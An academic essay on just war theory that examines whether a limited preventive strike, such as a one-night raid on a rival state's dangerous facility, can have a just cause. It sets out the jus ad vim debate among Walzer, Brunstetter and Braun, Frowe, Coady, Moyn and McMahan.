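# When a small preventive strike on another state's dangerous technology could have a just cause

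## Just cause, prevention and limited force

Suppose a government learns that a rival state is building a facility that may, in some years, produce something catastrophic. The rival has attacked nobody and, as far as anyone can tell, has no plan to. Talks have failed. The government could destroy the facility from the air in one night, killing perhaps twenty people.

Whether it may do so is a question for just war theory, a moral tradition that began roughly with Augustine of Hippo and still supplies most of the terms people use to argue about war. Its adherents reject both pacifism, which holds that resorting to war is always wrong, and political realism, which holds that morality does not constrain war. They separate jus ad bellum, the conditions for justly resorting to war, from jus in bello, the rules for conduct in war. Bombing the facility would be a resort to force, so jus ad bellum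 applies. Such strikes have a precedent in Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq had any nuclear weapon. Some writers now propose similar force against other states' AI programmes.

### Six conditions, and why just cause comes first

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Just War*, explains six conditions of jus ad bellum that theorists commonly recognise. On the standard view a war must meet every one of them:

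- There must be a just cause: an aim, or a wrong suffered or threatened, of a kind that can justify resort to armed force.
- The decision must come from a legitimate authority, which in practice has usually meant the government of a state.
- The state must have the right intention, so that it fights to achieve the just cause and does not use it as cover for something else.
- Force must have a reasonable prospect of success in achieving the just cause.
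- Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the harm prevented.
- Necessity requires that no less harmful means would do; its usual name in the ethics of war is "last resort".

The government in the example easily meets most of the requirements on this list. It has authority, its intention is clear, and a raid on a fixed building is likely to succeed. Necessity is harder to meet, because there is nearly always some chance of a peaceful solution. McMahan imagines a case in which immediate war has a 90 per cent chance of complete success and a peaceful alternative has a 30 per cent chance, but trying the peaceful means first would reduce the later chance of success by war to 60 per cent. If the necessity requirement forbids war in that case, he expects many people to doubt the requirement rather than conclude that the war is wrong. A government watching a facility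 near completion would reason in much the same way.

Proportionality may be the easiest condition to meet. Theorists usually allow for uncertainty by weighting each possible harm by its probability. A one-in-twenty chance of a million deaths is then 50,000 expected deaths, compared with twenty from the raid. Few moral philosophers would base a judgement on such a crude calculation, but a large enough feared harm will outweigh almost any harm a single night's bombing could do.

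Just cause restricts the types of aim that a state may pursue by force, whatever the balance of costs and benefits. McMahan infers that, when judging proportionality, a good effect counts in favour of war only if it belongs to the just cause or flows from achieving it. A war might teach soldiers about comradeship or give them exhilarating experiences, but nobody may weigh those benefits against the deaths of civilians. Similarly, the government in the example could not count damage to the rival's economy in favour of the raid. Right intention, necessity and prospect of success also depend on the just cause, since each concerns how a state pursues it, so one has to identify the cause before applying the other conditions. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that the theory is deontological, meaning that it can forbid a choice that would have the best outcome, and that it deals with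 outcomes through separate conditions.

A just cause is not enough to justify a war. In another of McMahan's examples, an aggressor wants a few economically insignificant and largely uninhabited islands. The victim would be defending itself against aggression, the least controversial just cause, but a war to keep the islands might be disproportionate if it killed very large numbers of conscripts.

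In *War*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar holds that only proportionality and necessity are strict requirements, because war might be a state's least awful option even when it fails the other tests. For him, the lack of a just cause matters mainly because it makes the people killed in the war less likely to be liable. A person is liable to be harmed for a given defensive purpose when, because of his own conduct, the harm would not wrong him. A state that harms people who are not liable needs a lesser-evil justification, so it must show that much greater harm would otherwise follow. Lazar's disagreement with the traditional account has little practical effect in a large war, since killing thousands of people who are not liable is so hard to justify. It could matter a good deal for a raid that killed almost nobody, because the lack of a just cause would count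 against the raid much less on Lazar's account but would still make it wrong on the traditional one.

Writers also disagree about which aims can justify war. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian, wrote in 1539 that the only just cause was harm already inflicted, and on the older view a state might fight to punish a wrong or recover what it had lost. Contemporary theorists agree only on defence against aggression, though many also accept rescuing people from massacre by their own government. McMahan regards this narrowing as a mistake of moral principle and traces it partly to the state-as-person analogy, the inference from what one person may do to another to what one state may do to another. Neither the older aims nor the contemporary ones clearly include removing a danger that nobody has yet turned against anyone.

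### Defence, pre-emption and prevention

The difficulty about the facility is timing. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* gives standard definitions of three kinds of force. Defence repels an attack in progress, pre-emptive force stops an imminent attack, and preventive force stops a feared harm that is not imminent.

Ukraine's resistance to Russia's February 2022 invasion is an example of defence. McMahan's example of pre-emption is the Six Day War of 1967, in which Israel, expecting an attack, struck first after Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, an international waterway, to Israeli shipping. His example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. He writes that Israel had reason to fear that Iraq, which had never signed the 1949 armistice agreements, would at some point use nuclear weapons against it, but no reason to fear a particular attack at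 a specific time.

Lazar describes a preventive war as one that begins before the enemy has any realistic plan of attack. McMahan's definition also counts force as preventive when the enemy has planned an attack in detail but won't launch it for two years. His definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much the other side has already done. The raid on the facility is preventive on either definition.

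Governments have a motive to blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive force. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the George W. Bush administration pledged to act "preemptively" even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. McMahan objects that this claims a right to preventive force while calling it preemption, which is less contentious. How near an attack must be to count as imminent is disputed, but a threat with no date or place is not imminent in any ordinary sense of the word.

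### What the law provides

The Charter of the United Nations contains the main legal rules. Article 2(4) requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". This right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

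Lawyers dispute whether Article 51 permits pre-emption. Many read it literally and conclude that a state must wait for the attack. Others accept force against an imminent attack. The High-level Panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 took this broader view. Kirgis (2004) reports in *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel on Threats* that the panel's members recognised that state practice had extended "armed attack" to cover an imminent threatened attack.

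There is far less doubt about prevention. McMahan, a critic of the orthodox moral theory, calls it uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal. The Panel said that a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, which Kirgis reads as a clear rejection of the American strategy of 2002. The law still allows preventive force if the Council orders it. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Council may find a threat to the peace and order military action against it, and the Panel thought this power broad enough to cover threats that are not imminent. A state may not decide on prevention by itself. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto such action, so a government that fears a facility in one of those five states, or in a state that one of them protects, has little hope of getting the Council's approval.

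None of this settles the moral question. A law has to work even when governments misjudge or invent threats, so an act might be morally permissible in a rare case even though a law permitting it would do great damage. Lazar thinks that necessity can in principle favour force long before an enemy attacks, but that the law should keep its restrictions because governments nearly always overestimate what force will achieve. McMahan likewise concludes that preventive war can be just in principle, but only very rarely in practice.

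### Force short of war

The discussion so far has relied heavily on the word "war", but most people would hardly call one night's bombing a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* (2005), an earlier entry than Lazar's, defined war as "actual, intentional and widespread armed conflict between political communities". A raid on one building is actual and intentional but not widespread.

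Limited force is armed force well below war in amount and duration, such as a single air strike or an act of sabotage. Further examples in Renic (2026), *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, are a temporary no-fly zone, a missile or drone strike to kill an enemy's leaders, and a special forces raid. Some theorists want a separate set of conditions, called jus ad vim, for resorting to such force.

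Even a small strike is subject to the law on the use of force. Article 2(4) refers to "force" rather than "war", and bombing a single building on another state's territory is a use of force against that state. McMahan says the strike on Osirak was technically an act of war and clearly illegal, though it did not progress to full-scale war. He nonetheless thinks there is a very strong moral case for it.

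The definition also has a practical problem. An attacker cannot control how its rival responds, and a raid that sets off a war is part of that war. A government that calls its planned strike limited is therefore predicting what its rival will do. For this reason Renic, following the political theorist Daniel Brunstetter, gives great weight to the probability of escalation.

### Two separate questions

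The raid on the facility is unusual in being both small and early, and each feature raises a question about just cause.

One question is whether a lesser cause can justify smaller force. Nobody denies that a small strike does less harm than a war and so meets the requirement of proportionality more easily. The dispute is about whether its size also changes what can count as a just cause. Suppose, in a case that doesn't involve prevention, that a rival state's coastguard has shot at a fishing boat, killed two of the crew and gone home. Hardly anyone thinks this wrong could justify a war, but it might be asked whether it could justify sinking one empty patrol boat.

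The other question, about prevention, is whether a harm that has not yet begun can supply a just cause. We can separate this from the question of scale by imagining that a neighbour has decided to launch a full invasion in two years, and that only a full war today would stop it. If such a war lacks a just cause, the reason cannot be that the feared harm is too small.

Because the questions are independent, they allow four combinations of answers, each with its own verdict on the facility.

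| | A harm not yet begun can supply a cause | A harm not yet begun cannot supply a cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller force needs only a lesser cause** | The raid may have a just cause even if the danger could not justify a war. | The raid has no just cause, though a small strike might answer a small wrong already done. |
| **The same standard holds at every scale** | The raid may have a just cause, but only if the danger is of a kind that could also justify a war. | Neither a raid nor a war has a just cause. |

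A writer can therefore be permissive on one question and restrictive on the other. McMahan, for example, accepts prevention, at least in principle, but does not lower the standard for smaller uses of force. He holds that the same kind of offence, one that can provide a just cause for war, may make a country liable to "preventive attack or preventive war". Vitoria belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. He argued that a prince may not draw the sword against foreigners who have done no wrong, just as he may not draw it against his own innocent subjects, and this argument makes no exception for brief uses of force. (His position excludes even pre-emption, whereas most modern writers who reject prevention allow force against an imminent attack.) The top right-hand cell would suit someone who accepts sinking the patrol boat in reply to the shooting but rejects any strike on a facility that has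 harmed nobody.

The guidelines that the United Nations High-level Panel proposed to the Security Council treat the seriousness of a threat and the scale of the response as separate criteria. The threat must be "of a kind, and sufficiently clear and serious," to justify military force on the face of it. The scale, duration and intensity of the action must be the minimum necessary to meet that threat. The Panel set no lower threshold of seriousness for smaller operations. Its guidelines were for the Council and not for states acting alone, so they don't support a unilateral raid, but they show that an argument for one must address both cause and scale. The fact that a raid would last a single night is relevant to its scale, but not to whether a rival that has attacked nobody has given any cause for force. Evidence that the danger is real can help answer whether prevention is justified, without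 showing that a lower standard applies to small strikes.

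## The case for a looser standard for small-scale force

The political theorist Michael Walzer did more than anyone to start the argument that the size of an operation affects what can justify it. His *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived just war theory, and in 2006 he wrote a new preface to it about force short of war. In *Arguing About War*, a talk presenting the preface, Walzer (2006) took his main example from Iraq. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of 2003, other states contained Saddam Hussein's government with an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. International law treats stopping ships on the high seas and bombing radar stations as acts of war, but Walzer thinks it is common sense that they are very different from actual warfare. He asks his audience to compare Iraq before and after March 2003, and says the smaller measures lack war's "unpredictable and often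 catastrophic consequences".

He concludes that just war theory needs another part, jus ad vim, which would permit more than the theory of war does without being "overly tolerant". As Providence (2021) points out, he does not confine jus ad vim to counter-terrorism. He sees it as a third moral framework, between the rules of combat and the rules of police work.

Walzer is also more permissive about prevention when the operation is small. He rejects preventive war but holds that the arguments against it do not apply to preventive force short of war. When an audience member asked whether the Western powers could justly have attacked Nazi Germany in the 1930s if Hitler had never occupied the Rhineland or annexed Austria, Walzer answered that a war would have been unjust but that limited force might have been justified.

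Walzer says preventive force can be just only against a brutal regime that has acted aggressively or murderously in the past and gives reason to think it might do so again. In *Jus ad Vim and the Just Use of Lethal Force-Short-of-War*, Ford extends this condition from governments to any group that has little regard for human rights, has a proven record of unjust killing and will probably continue. The rival in the opening example has attacked nobody, so neither version covers even a small raid on its facility unless the rival has massacred its own people. Walzer may not apply the condition strictly, since he defended the idea of an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites by pointing to what Iran's leaders were saying.

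Iraq is an awkward example of force that does little harm. A former British diplomat who had worked on Iraq at the United Nations told Walzer that sanctions had caused immense suffering and perhaps several hundred thousand deaths. Walzer had already condemned any blockade that deprives civilians of food and medicine. He replied that the sanctions had succeeded, which does not address the suffering and deaths. Ford, drawing on the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, observes that only the no-fly zones directly involved violence. If the diplomat was right, the most harmful part of containment was the sanctions, which used little or no armed force, and we can learn little about air strikes from their record.

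### From less harm to more causes

Walzer left the details to others. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun worked out a fuller theory at a time when the Obama administration had increased drone strikes in Pakistan sixfold. Brunstetter and Braun (2013), in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, argue in roughly four steps:

1. Limited force is less destructive than war, and its effects are easier to predict.
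2. A state that can respond with less harm can respond proportionately to lesser wrongs.
3. Defence of oneself or of others remains the only just cause, but "defence" covers more when the force is limited.
4. Some wrongs therefore justify a limited strike although they would not justify a war.

Supporters of a looser standard count terrorist bombings, attacks on embassies or military installations, and the kidnapping of citizens among the wrongs that can justify limited force. They also include imminent terrorist attacks and humanitarian catastrophes that are under way or impending. These causes mostly raise only the question of scale, because someone has already committed the wrong or is about to. The coastguard's shooting of two fishermen would presumably qualify too.

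The claim about predictability is open to doubt. Brunstetter and Braun cite research by the New America Foundation, a think tank, which found that the share of civilians among those killed by drones in Pakistan had fallen sharply. But they add that casualty figures are incomplete evidence, because precise weapons may lead governments to use force more often and may leave weak states at the mercy of strong ones. Even if an air force can predict what a bomb will destroy, it may not be able to predict how its own government's aims will change. In Libya in 2011, which Brunstetter and Braun also discuss, NATO began with a no-fly zone to protect civilians and ended up pursuing regime change.

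Even if limited force always did little harm, that would only make it easier to meet the requirement of proportionality. It would not show that more wrongs give just cause for it. Ford contrasts the 1976 raid on Entebbe in Uganda, in which Israeli commandos rescued 102 hostages, with the Pacific War against Japan, which he also considers justified but which killed vastly more people, many of them innocent. Entebbe seems to support Brunstetter and Braun, because the hostage-taking justified a raid and surely would not have justified anything like the Pacific War. But anyone who, like McMahan, thinks scale is irrelevant to just cause can say that rescuing innocent people is the right type of cause for a war, and that a war over 102 hostages would be wrong only because of the harm it would do. Both views imply that the raid was justified and that such a war would not have been, so the example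 doesn't favor either.

### Restraints on the wider permission

Brunstetter and Braun recognize that a broader just cause could permit too much violence. They relax only one other condition, last resort, and tighten most of the rest.

The looser standard requires a state to try some diplomacy before using limited force, and to give priority to police-style measures such as gathering intelligence, freezing terrorists' assets and working with other governments. Its proponents would demand more before a war. But the standard still requires "an imminent threat" and conditions that rule out policing. The imminence requirement has an odd result for wrongs that are already over. If the coastguard has gone home and shows no sign of shooting at anyone again, the fishermen's government has a just cause but may not act on it.

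Brunstetter and Braun would protect civilians more strictly when force is limited than in war. Many theorists accept that a soldier in a just war may cause civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, and Walzer allows the rules protecting civilians to give way in a supreme emergency. Brunstetter and Braun reject both exceptions for limited force because the wrong that provoked it is smaller, and so justifies less harm to bystanders, and because modern weapons should make that harm easier to avoid. Yet they concede that strikes will inevitably kill some civilians, and they do not say how many would be too many. Ford suggests permitting either no foreseeable civilian deaths or only as many as would be acceptable in an ordinary police operation. A raid expected to kill twenty people at the facility would be very hard to defend by Ford's standard if most of them were cleaners and civilian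 engineers.

They also argue for a stricter requirement of legitimate authority. States would normally need approval from the UN Security Council, though they could argue for exceptions in hard cases or where the Council's procedure is flawed.

Their new condition is a low probability of escalation, which they define as the elevation of hostilities to war. This condition follows from the case for a broader cause. Limited force is permitted for more causes than war because it lacks war's consequences, so the wider permission does not cover a strike that will probably bring about those consequences. A state must keep reassessing the risk as circumstances change.

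The standard is less clear when the risk of escalation is high. In the original article, Brunstetter and Braun write that one could then argue that the strike is unjustifiable, and that the stricter rules for war must apply to it. A restatement on the blog of Ethics & International Affairs (2013) says more firmly that limited strikes are unjustifiable if escalation is highly probable, even when there is a just cause. The original wording might let a government with a just cause for war carry out a risky strike if the strike met all the conditions for a war, whereas the restatement would forbid it.

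Finally, Brunstetter and Braun regard limited force as an alternative to war rather than a step toward it. Walzer had said that force short of war obviously comes before war itself. A government might infer from this that it may go to war once its limited strikes have failed, and they want to block that inference.

### The exception for weapons programmes

Brunstetter and Braun's position on weapons of mass destruction is hard to reconcile with these restraints. They approve limited force when a state with such weapons is on the brink of collapse, or when a government is about to use them on its own population. They say that strikes to stop a state from acquiring the weapons "require a caveat". They suggest, for example, that if Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons and limited strikes had a good chance of removing the threat, the strikes "should be tried even if their failure would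 lead to a war".

It is unclear what is supposed to be imminent in this case, since a state that is about to acquire a bomb may not be about to use it. Brunstetter and Braun call the strikes preemptive, but by the definitions given earlier they are preventive, because nobody expects an attack at any particular time. If an imminent acquisition counts as an imminent threat, the imminence requirement rules out many fewer strikes than it appears to. Brunstetter and Braun also ask what a state should do if the threat is "looming instead of imminent", but they leave the question open.

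The exception is also incompatible with the escalation condition. If a strike has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the programme and failure would mean war, the probability of war is at least 40 per cent, which is not low. A government that strikes first and expects to fight if the strike fails is also using limited force as a step towards war.

One could defend the exception by appealing to the size of the danger. A nuclear attack might kill so many people that preventing it justifies a substantial risk of conventional war. That may be correct, but the just cause would then depend on the gravity of the feared harm rather than the smallness of the strike. Anyone who argues this way needs an independent reason to think that a harm not yet begun can supply a just cause. In any case, the exception would not cover the facility in the opening example, because a danger that may materialise some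 years from now is looming at most.

### Just cause and escalation in Brunstetter's later work

Brunstetter returned to these problems in *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021), the first book-length theory of jus ad vim. He still accepts more just causes for limited force than for war, but he explains more fully where limited force is needed. According to Christian Braun's *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022), the book locates limited force in areas of "contested and fragmented sovereignty". Police methods there are too weak to deal with armed groups, and the full force that war permits seems excessive. This is a better reason for an intermediate set of rules than the small size of some operations. It applies less well to a guarded facility in a state that firmly controls its territory, although Brunstetter also discusses limited air strikes.

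Brunstetter also restricts the aims of limited force. Paul Vicars, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, explains that Brunstetter expects only a "morally truncated victory". A state may try to restore enough order for policing to resume, or to contain an evil, but it may not try to topple the regime responsible.

Brunstetter is stricter about escalation than he was in 2013. Before acting, a state must carry out a "Rubicon assessment", in which it asks whether a conventional war would be justifiable or whether it should use limited force instead, and makes sure that the force it chooses will not trigger such a war. In passages that Vicars quotes, Brunstetter says that only acts with a "relatively small chance" of leading to war can be justified, and that states should not think of trying limited force first and going to war if it fails. On their face, these statements rule out the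 2013 exception for weapons programmes.

The same principle can also count in favour of force. According to the Strategy Bridge review, Brunstetter would let a state act to stop atrocities from escalating, weapons of mass destruction from proliferating, or a local conflict from becoming a regional one. A government worried about the facility could then risk escalation whether or not it strikes, since either the strike or the weapons might start a war. It would have to compare the two risks, which the ordinary proportionality condition already requires.

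Vicars mainly objects that the theory depends on a presumption against war. Brunstetter treats escalation as the opposite of restraint, but just war theorists have always tried to restrain war by limiting its aims and conduct. If a particular war would be just, it is not obvious why the risk of it should weigh so heavily against a strike. Brunstetter answers that war brings wide and unpredictable destruction. This is a good reason for caution even about just wars, but it does not show that escalation to a just war would be wrong. Vicars thinks readers who reject the presumption can still use the theory as practical advice.

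### Should small force require less reluctance?

Coady rejected Walzer's proposal in *Morality and Political Violence* (2008), before Brunstetter and Braun developed it. He accepts that a government should be more reluctant to launch an invasion than to send in a small armed unit. But he thinks that political violence on any scale must be used only with genuine reluctance, and he sees no need for a separate, more permissive theory. He also warns that such a theory would encourage unnecessary and unjust uses of force.

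Brunstetter and Braun reply that they keep the requirement of reluctance and only reduce what a state must do before it may act. Their account of drone strikes gives Coady some support. They suggest that drones made large military deployments seem less necessary, but that officials did not apply last resort to the strikes themselves, because killing suspected terrorists had become the default tactic. Jus ad vim cannot have caused that habit, since the theory had hardly been developed at the time, and Brunstetter and Braun hope the theory will correct it. Still, the habit shows how readily a government can stop being reluctant once each use of force seems to risk little.

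The requirement of necessity resolves part of the disagreement. If six more months of talks have a fair chance of success, a government should hold them before starting a war, because a war would do so much damage. But it might reasonably refuse to wait that long before an act of sabotage that would hurt nobody. So the same test requires less waiting when the force is less harmful. If this is all Brunstetter and Braun mean by a less exacting last resort, Coady can agree with them, and the standard is no looser.

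Ford thinks Coady's concerns are important but do not defeat jus ad vim. In a war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants without warning and may knowingly cause some civilian deaths. He argues that a separate category for limited force would stop people from stretching the definition of war, and with it those permissions, to cover every violent conflict. This argument supports distinct rules about killing but not the acceptance of lesser causes, and the rules Ford proposes are more restrictive than those of war.

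### The redundancy objection

The philosopher Helen Frowe doubts that jus ad vim adds anything. In *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016), she argues that the ordinary conditions of jus ad bellum, properly understood, are already sufficient. Brunstetter and Braun had complained that those conditions do not offer "sufficient leverage" for assessing limited force. Frowe remarks in a note that this sounds as if Brunstetter and Braun were shaping principles to fit verdicts they had already reached.

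She argues that the wide range of harms covered by proportionality includes the harms of escalation. Suppose the raid on the facility would kill twenty people and carry a one-in-twenty chance of a war that kills 100,000. The expected toll is then 5,020 deaths. A government that counted only the twenty would be misapplying the proportionality condition, so we do not need a new condition to explain its mistake.

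Frowe makes a similar point about Libya. Brunstetter and Braun, citing the political theorist James Pattison, had suggested that just war theory lacks the concepts to judge an intervention that begins permissibly and later becomes objectionable. Frowe answers that jus ad bellum was never a single judgement made at the outset, and that a war becomes unjust if it becomes disproportionate to its just cause. Pattison told her that Brunstetter and Braun had misunderstood him. She also denies that precise weapons better satisfy the rule of discrimination, which allows force to be aimed only at combatants. A precise missile may do less collateral harm to bystanders, but an attacker can also aim a cruder weapon only at combatants.

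In his rejoinder, *Jus ad Vim*, Brunstetter (2016) traces his dispute with Frowe to two opposed ways of thinking about war. He takes Frowe to be a revisionist, someone who judges killing in war by individual rights and responsibilities and denies that a state of war gives fighters special privileges. He starts from Walzer's view that different moral rules apply in peace and in war. He sees a grey area between law enforcement and war where the rules are unclear, and it troubles him that the United States uses the language of just war to defend targeted killing there.

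In a short reply, Frowe says that none of her criticisms depends on revisionism, since traditional theorists also apply jus ad bellum throughout a conflict and count escalation as a harm. She accuses Brunstetter of confusing law with morality, because moral principles cover limited force even if legal frameworks neglect it.

Frowe's argument is stronger, because an appeal to rival schools does not answer points that both schools accept. The escalation condition could still add something if it were a bar that no benefit could outweigh when war is highly probable. Suppose the raid on the facility would prevent 50,000 expected deaths but raise the chance of war to one in three, making the expected toll about 33,000. On this crude arithmetic the raid is proportionate, but a bar on likely escalation would forbid it. Here jus ad vim would be more restrictive than ordinary jus ad bellum. But Brunstetter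 and Braun's 2013 exception covers this sort of case. Once they lift the bar for catastrophic weapons, the government must again weigh the risk of war against the danger from the weapons, as it would under proportionality.

Even if a separate theory of small-scale force is redundant, the dispute about just cause remains. If ordinary jus ad bellum already permits small-scale force in response to lesser wrongs, Brunstetter and Braun are right that such wrongs can justify a strike and mistaken only in thinking that this requires a new theory. If it does not, they have made a more serious mistake by approving strikes that lack a just cause.

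### Small force that never ends

Critics also worry about what happens when a government finds each small use of force easy to justify. Christian Enemark, who writes on the ethics of drones, discusses the danger of perpetual force, or vis perpetua. Christian Braun finds the strongest version of this concern in *Humane*, legal historian Samuel Moyn's history of attempts to make war less cruel, although Moyn does not discuss jus ad vim directly. Moyn argues that limited uses of force are "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space" because they seem more humane.

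Moyn's main evidence is the Obama administration's campaign of drone strikes and commando raids. Obama required near-certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured before any strike, which is more than the laws of war demand. Moyn argues that this restraint helped to cover a questionable expansion of American military action around the world, and that many critics stopped asking whether the war should continue. He points to an activist who interrupted a speech by Obama in 2013 and urged him to use force more humanely, but did not demand an end to the war.

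This objection is uncomfortable for Brunstetter because his restraints might make the problem worse. A strike that endangers few civilians and is unlikely to start a war is easier to accept and therefore to repeat. If a government raids a rival's rebuilt facilities twice a year for ten years and kills twenty people each time, it kills 400 people, even though no single raid seemed excessive.

Brunstetter largely agrees with Moyn about the drone campaigns and developed his theory partly in response to their abuses. He requires a state to work out what limited force can achieve before deciding whether to use it, which should discourage strikes without a clear end. When limited force has failed, however, he allows limited punitive force to keep an uncontained evil continually in check, and retribution to teach an offender that misbehaviour will bring punishment, according to The Strategy Bridge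 review. Both remain subject to his limits on escalation and civilian harm, but neither has an obvious stopping point.

Christian Braun believes that Brunstetter and Moyn can both be right. He accepts limited force as a tool for maintaining a just order, and wants states to reduce the need for force through mediation, demobilisation, development and reconciliation. That is sensible advice, but a government that followed it would still have to decide when to stop striking.

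Moyn's evidence concerns campaigns against scattered armed groups, which no single attack could have defeated. A strike on a facility can destroy its target in one night, but the rival may rebuild. Brunstetter and Braun ask what would keep a weapons threat from returning, but do not answer. If the government's only plan is to strike again whenever construction resumes, it should judge the whole likely series of raids before launching the first. If each raid carries an independent one-in-twenty risk of war, ten raids carry a combined risk of about 40 per cent.

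## The case for one standard of just cause at every scale

Brunstetter and Braun assume that a war needs a weightier cause than a single strike. McMahan argues instead, in *Just Cause for War* (2005), that just cause restricts the types of aim that force may serve and "is not a matter of scale". He treats the amount of good and harm the force would do as a question of proportionality. If he is right, a state needs the same type of cause to bomb one building as to invade a country, and supporters of jus ad vim are mistaken to relax the requirement for smaller uses of force.

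### Type and magnitude

One of McMahan's arguments is that if just cause required a very great good, a government would pointlessly have to measure the same good twice, once for just cause and again for proportionality. For limited force, this would be worse than pointless, because a state with a modest grievance and an almost harmless remedy would fail the just cause test even though it passed the proportionality test.

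He also appeals to common beliefs about individual killing. In his version of Dostoyevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov kills the miserly old moneylender and divides her wealth among many poor people, whose combined gains greatly outweigh her loss. Most people think Raskolnikov has the wrong kind of justification, rather than a good one that falls slightly short, and they would presumably still think so if he had helped twice as many people. In the same way, a state may not go to war to stimulate the world economy, however large the gains.

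A small wrong can still be of the right type to give a just cause for war. McMahan imagines a neighbouring state about to capture an acre of our land on the border, which it considers holy and we use as a rubbish dump. Many people believe that a state has a just cause to defend its territory against even partial annexation. If they are right, we have a just cause for war over the dump. The war would still be wrong, but only because it would be disproportionate.

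McMahan is writing about war, but his reasoning has two consequences for limited force. First, it may permit some small uses of force without loosening the standard of just cause. If our border guards could keep the acre by wrecking two empty bulldozers, they would already have a just cause, and the harm might well be proportionate. Second, it rules out some small uses of force even when they would do great good. Suppose that sabotaging a rival's container port would divert so much trade to poorer countries that a million people escaped poverty. The rival has wronged nobody by running a port, so there is no just cause for the sabotage, even if it takes one night and injures no one.

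There is an exception for averting disaster. In another of McMahan's cases, a powerful state is about to invade a weaker one, which can defend itself only from positions inside a small neighbouring country. The neighbour refuses permission, as it has a right to. The weaker state might be justified in attacking the neighbour anyway, though nobody there is liable to attack. McMahan calls such a war morally justified but unjust, and mentions the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 as a rough historical parallel. Because its victims are innocent, the war can be justified only as the lesser evil. Force that only breaks machinery is easier to justify in this way than force that kills, so the restrictive consequence is weakest for the smallest operations. But most benefits of the wrong type, such as a boost to trade, don't qualify for the exception because they don't avert great harm.

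### How serious the wrong must be

McMahan derives the right types of aim from liability. For him, a war has a just cause when a group is morally responsible for a wrong, done or threatened, that makes it liable to military attack to prevent or correct that wrong. Since war kills and maims, he looks for wrongs so serious that a victim could permissibly kill the wrongdoer to stop them. Most people would include murder, torture, rape, kidnapping and enslavement. Many would add permanent expulsion from one's homeland, and perhaps theft that leaves the victim destitute. McMahan admits that this gives scale a role, but only as a minimum, above which he says size is irrelevant.

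This minimum is low by the standards of war. Most of the causes on Brunstetter and Braun's list, such as terrorist bombings, exceed it, so McMahan can accept them as just causes without a second standard.

McMahan can probably also accept the sinking of the empty patrol boat. Since the shooting is over, the sinking would have to prevent or correct something else. McMahan allows deterrence to be a just cause when the original wrong has made further wrongs more likely, because the wrongdoer is then partly responsible for the added danger. If other coastguards would treat an unanswered shooting as permission to do the same, the fishermen's government has a just cause for sinking the boat. In this case the single standard is more permissive, since Brunstetter and Braun also require an imminent threat.

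In *Just Cause and 'Right Intention'*, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff (2014) accuses McMahan of contradicting himself by first excluding scale from just cause and then admitting it. He says of McMahan's admission that "conceding a contradiction does not make it go away". The example of the acre shows why this matters. Nobody may kill to keep a rubbish dump, so the acre falls below the minimum if we ask whether this particular wrong could justify killing. It passes only if we ask whether wrongs of its general type, seizures of territory, could justify killing, and by that test just causes are very easy to find.

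I think "type" in McMahan's essay has to bear both readings, and neither is entirely comfortable.

The acre needs the second reading, and the minimum needs the first.

McMahan has a partial answer. The minimum concerns only whether one killing could be a fitting response to the wrong, and the harms of the whole war are a matter for proportionality. The minimum also prevents many small benefits from adding up to a justification for killing. More victims can justify more force, but for some wrongs, no number of victims can justify killing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka uses the example of tickling in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005). Even a million people may not kill to save themselves from being tickled, although a large enough group might be allowed to break the tickler's arm.

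McMahan has since changed his view of the minimum. *Proportionality and Just Cause* (McMahan 2014), a reply to the philosopher Frances Kamm, describes a government that restricts religion, censors the press, bans strikes, forces people into jobs, rigs elections and jails dissenters for short terms. Each of these wrongs makes the officials liable to some harm, but not to being killed. If the same officials are responsible for all of them, the harms may add up to something as bad as death. Ending the whole set of abuses could then be a just cause for revolution or intervention. So the amount of wrongdoing can affect whether there is a just cause, but the size of the planned operation still cannot, nor can benefits other than preventing or correcting a wrong.

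The 2014 paper also explains how a state can have a just cause for a war that it must not fight. A person is liable to be harmed only if his action threatens unjustified harm and he is morally responsible for that threat. Harming him must also be necessary and proportionate, which depends on circumstances. If a man is about to murder me and I can stop him only by killing him, he is liable to be killed. If I can stop him by shooting him in the leg, he is liable only to that. McMahan holds that a just cause requires the people attacked to meet only the first two conditions, which makes them "potentially" liable. The seriousness of the threat and their degree of responsibility for it set an upper limit on the harm that may be done to them. A lesser wrong therefore permits less harm, which is much of what Brunstetter and Braun wanted.

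### Must the cause be grave enough for war?

Hurka sets a higher bar in a note to *Proportionality and Necessity*, where he requires a just cause to be above a threshold of seriousness as well as of the right type. He bases this on a distinction between independent just causes, which can justify resort to war by themselves, and conditional ones, which become legitimate aims only once there is an independent cause. Disarming an aggressor, deterring future aggression and ending lesser humanitarian wrongs are conditional causes. Hurka thinks most people would have condemned a war fought only to free Afghan women from the Taliban. But the women's liberation counted in the war's favour once the Taliban had given an independent cause by harbouring terrorists.

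Suppose that another state wrongly imprisons one of our citizens. If this were an independent just cause, we could add the benefits of disarming that state to the benefit of freeing the citizen, and the total might make a war proportionate. But disarmament could not have justified the war by itself, and it is hard to believe that one wrongful arrest changes that. Hurka's threshold avoids this result because the arrest is not serious enough to count as an independent just cause.

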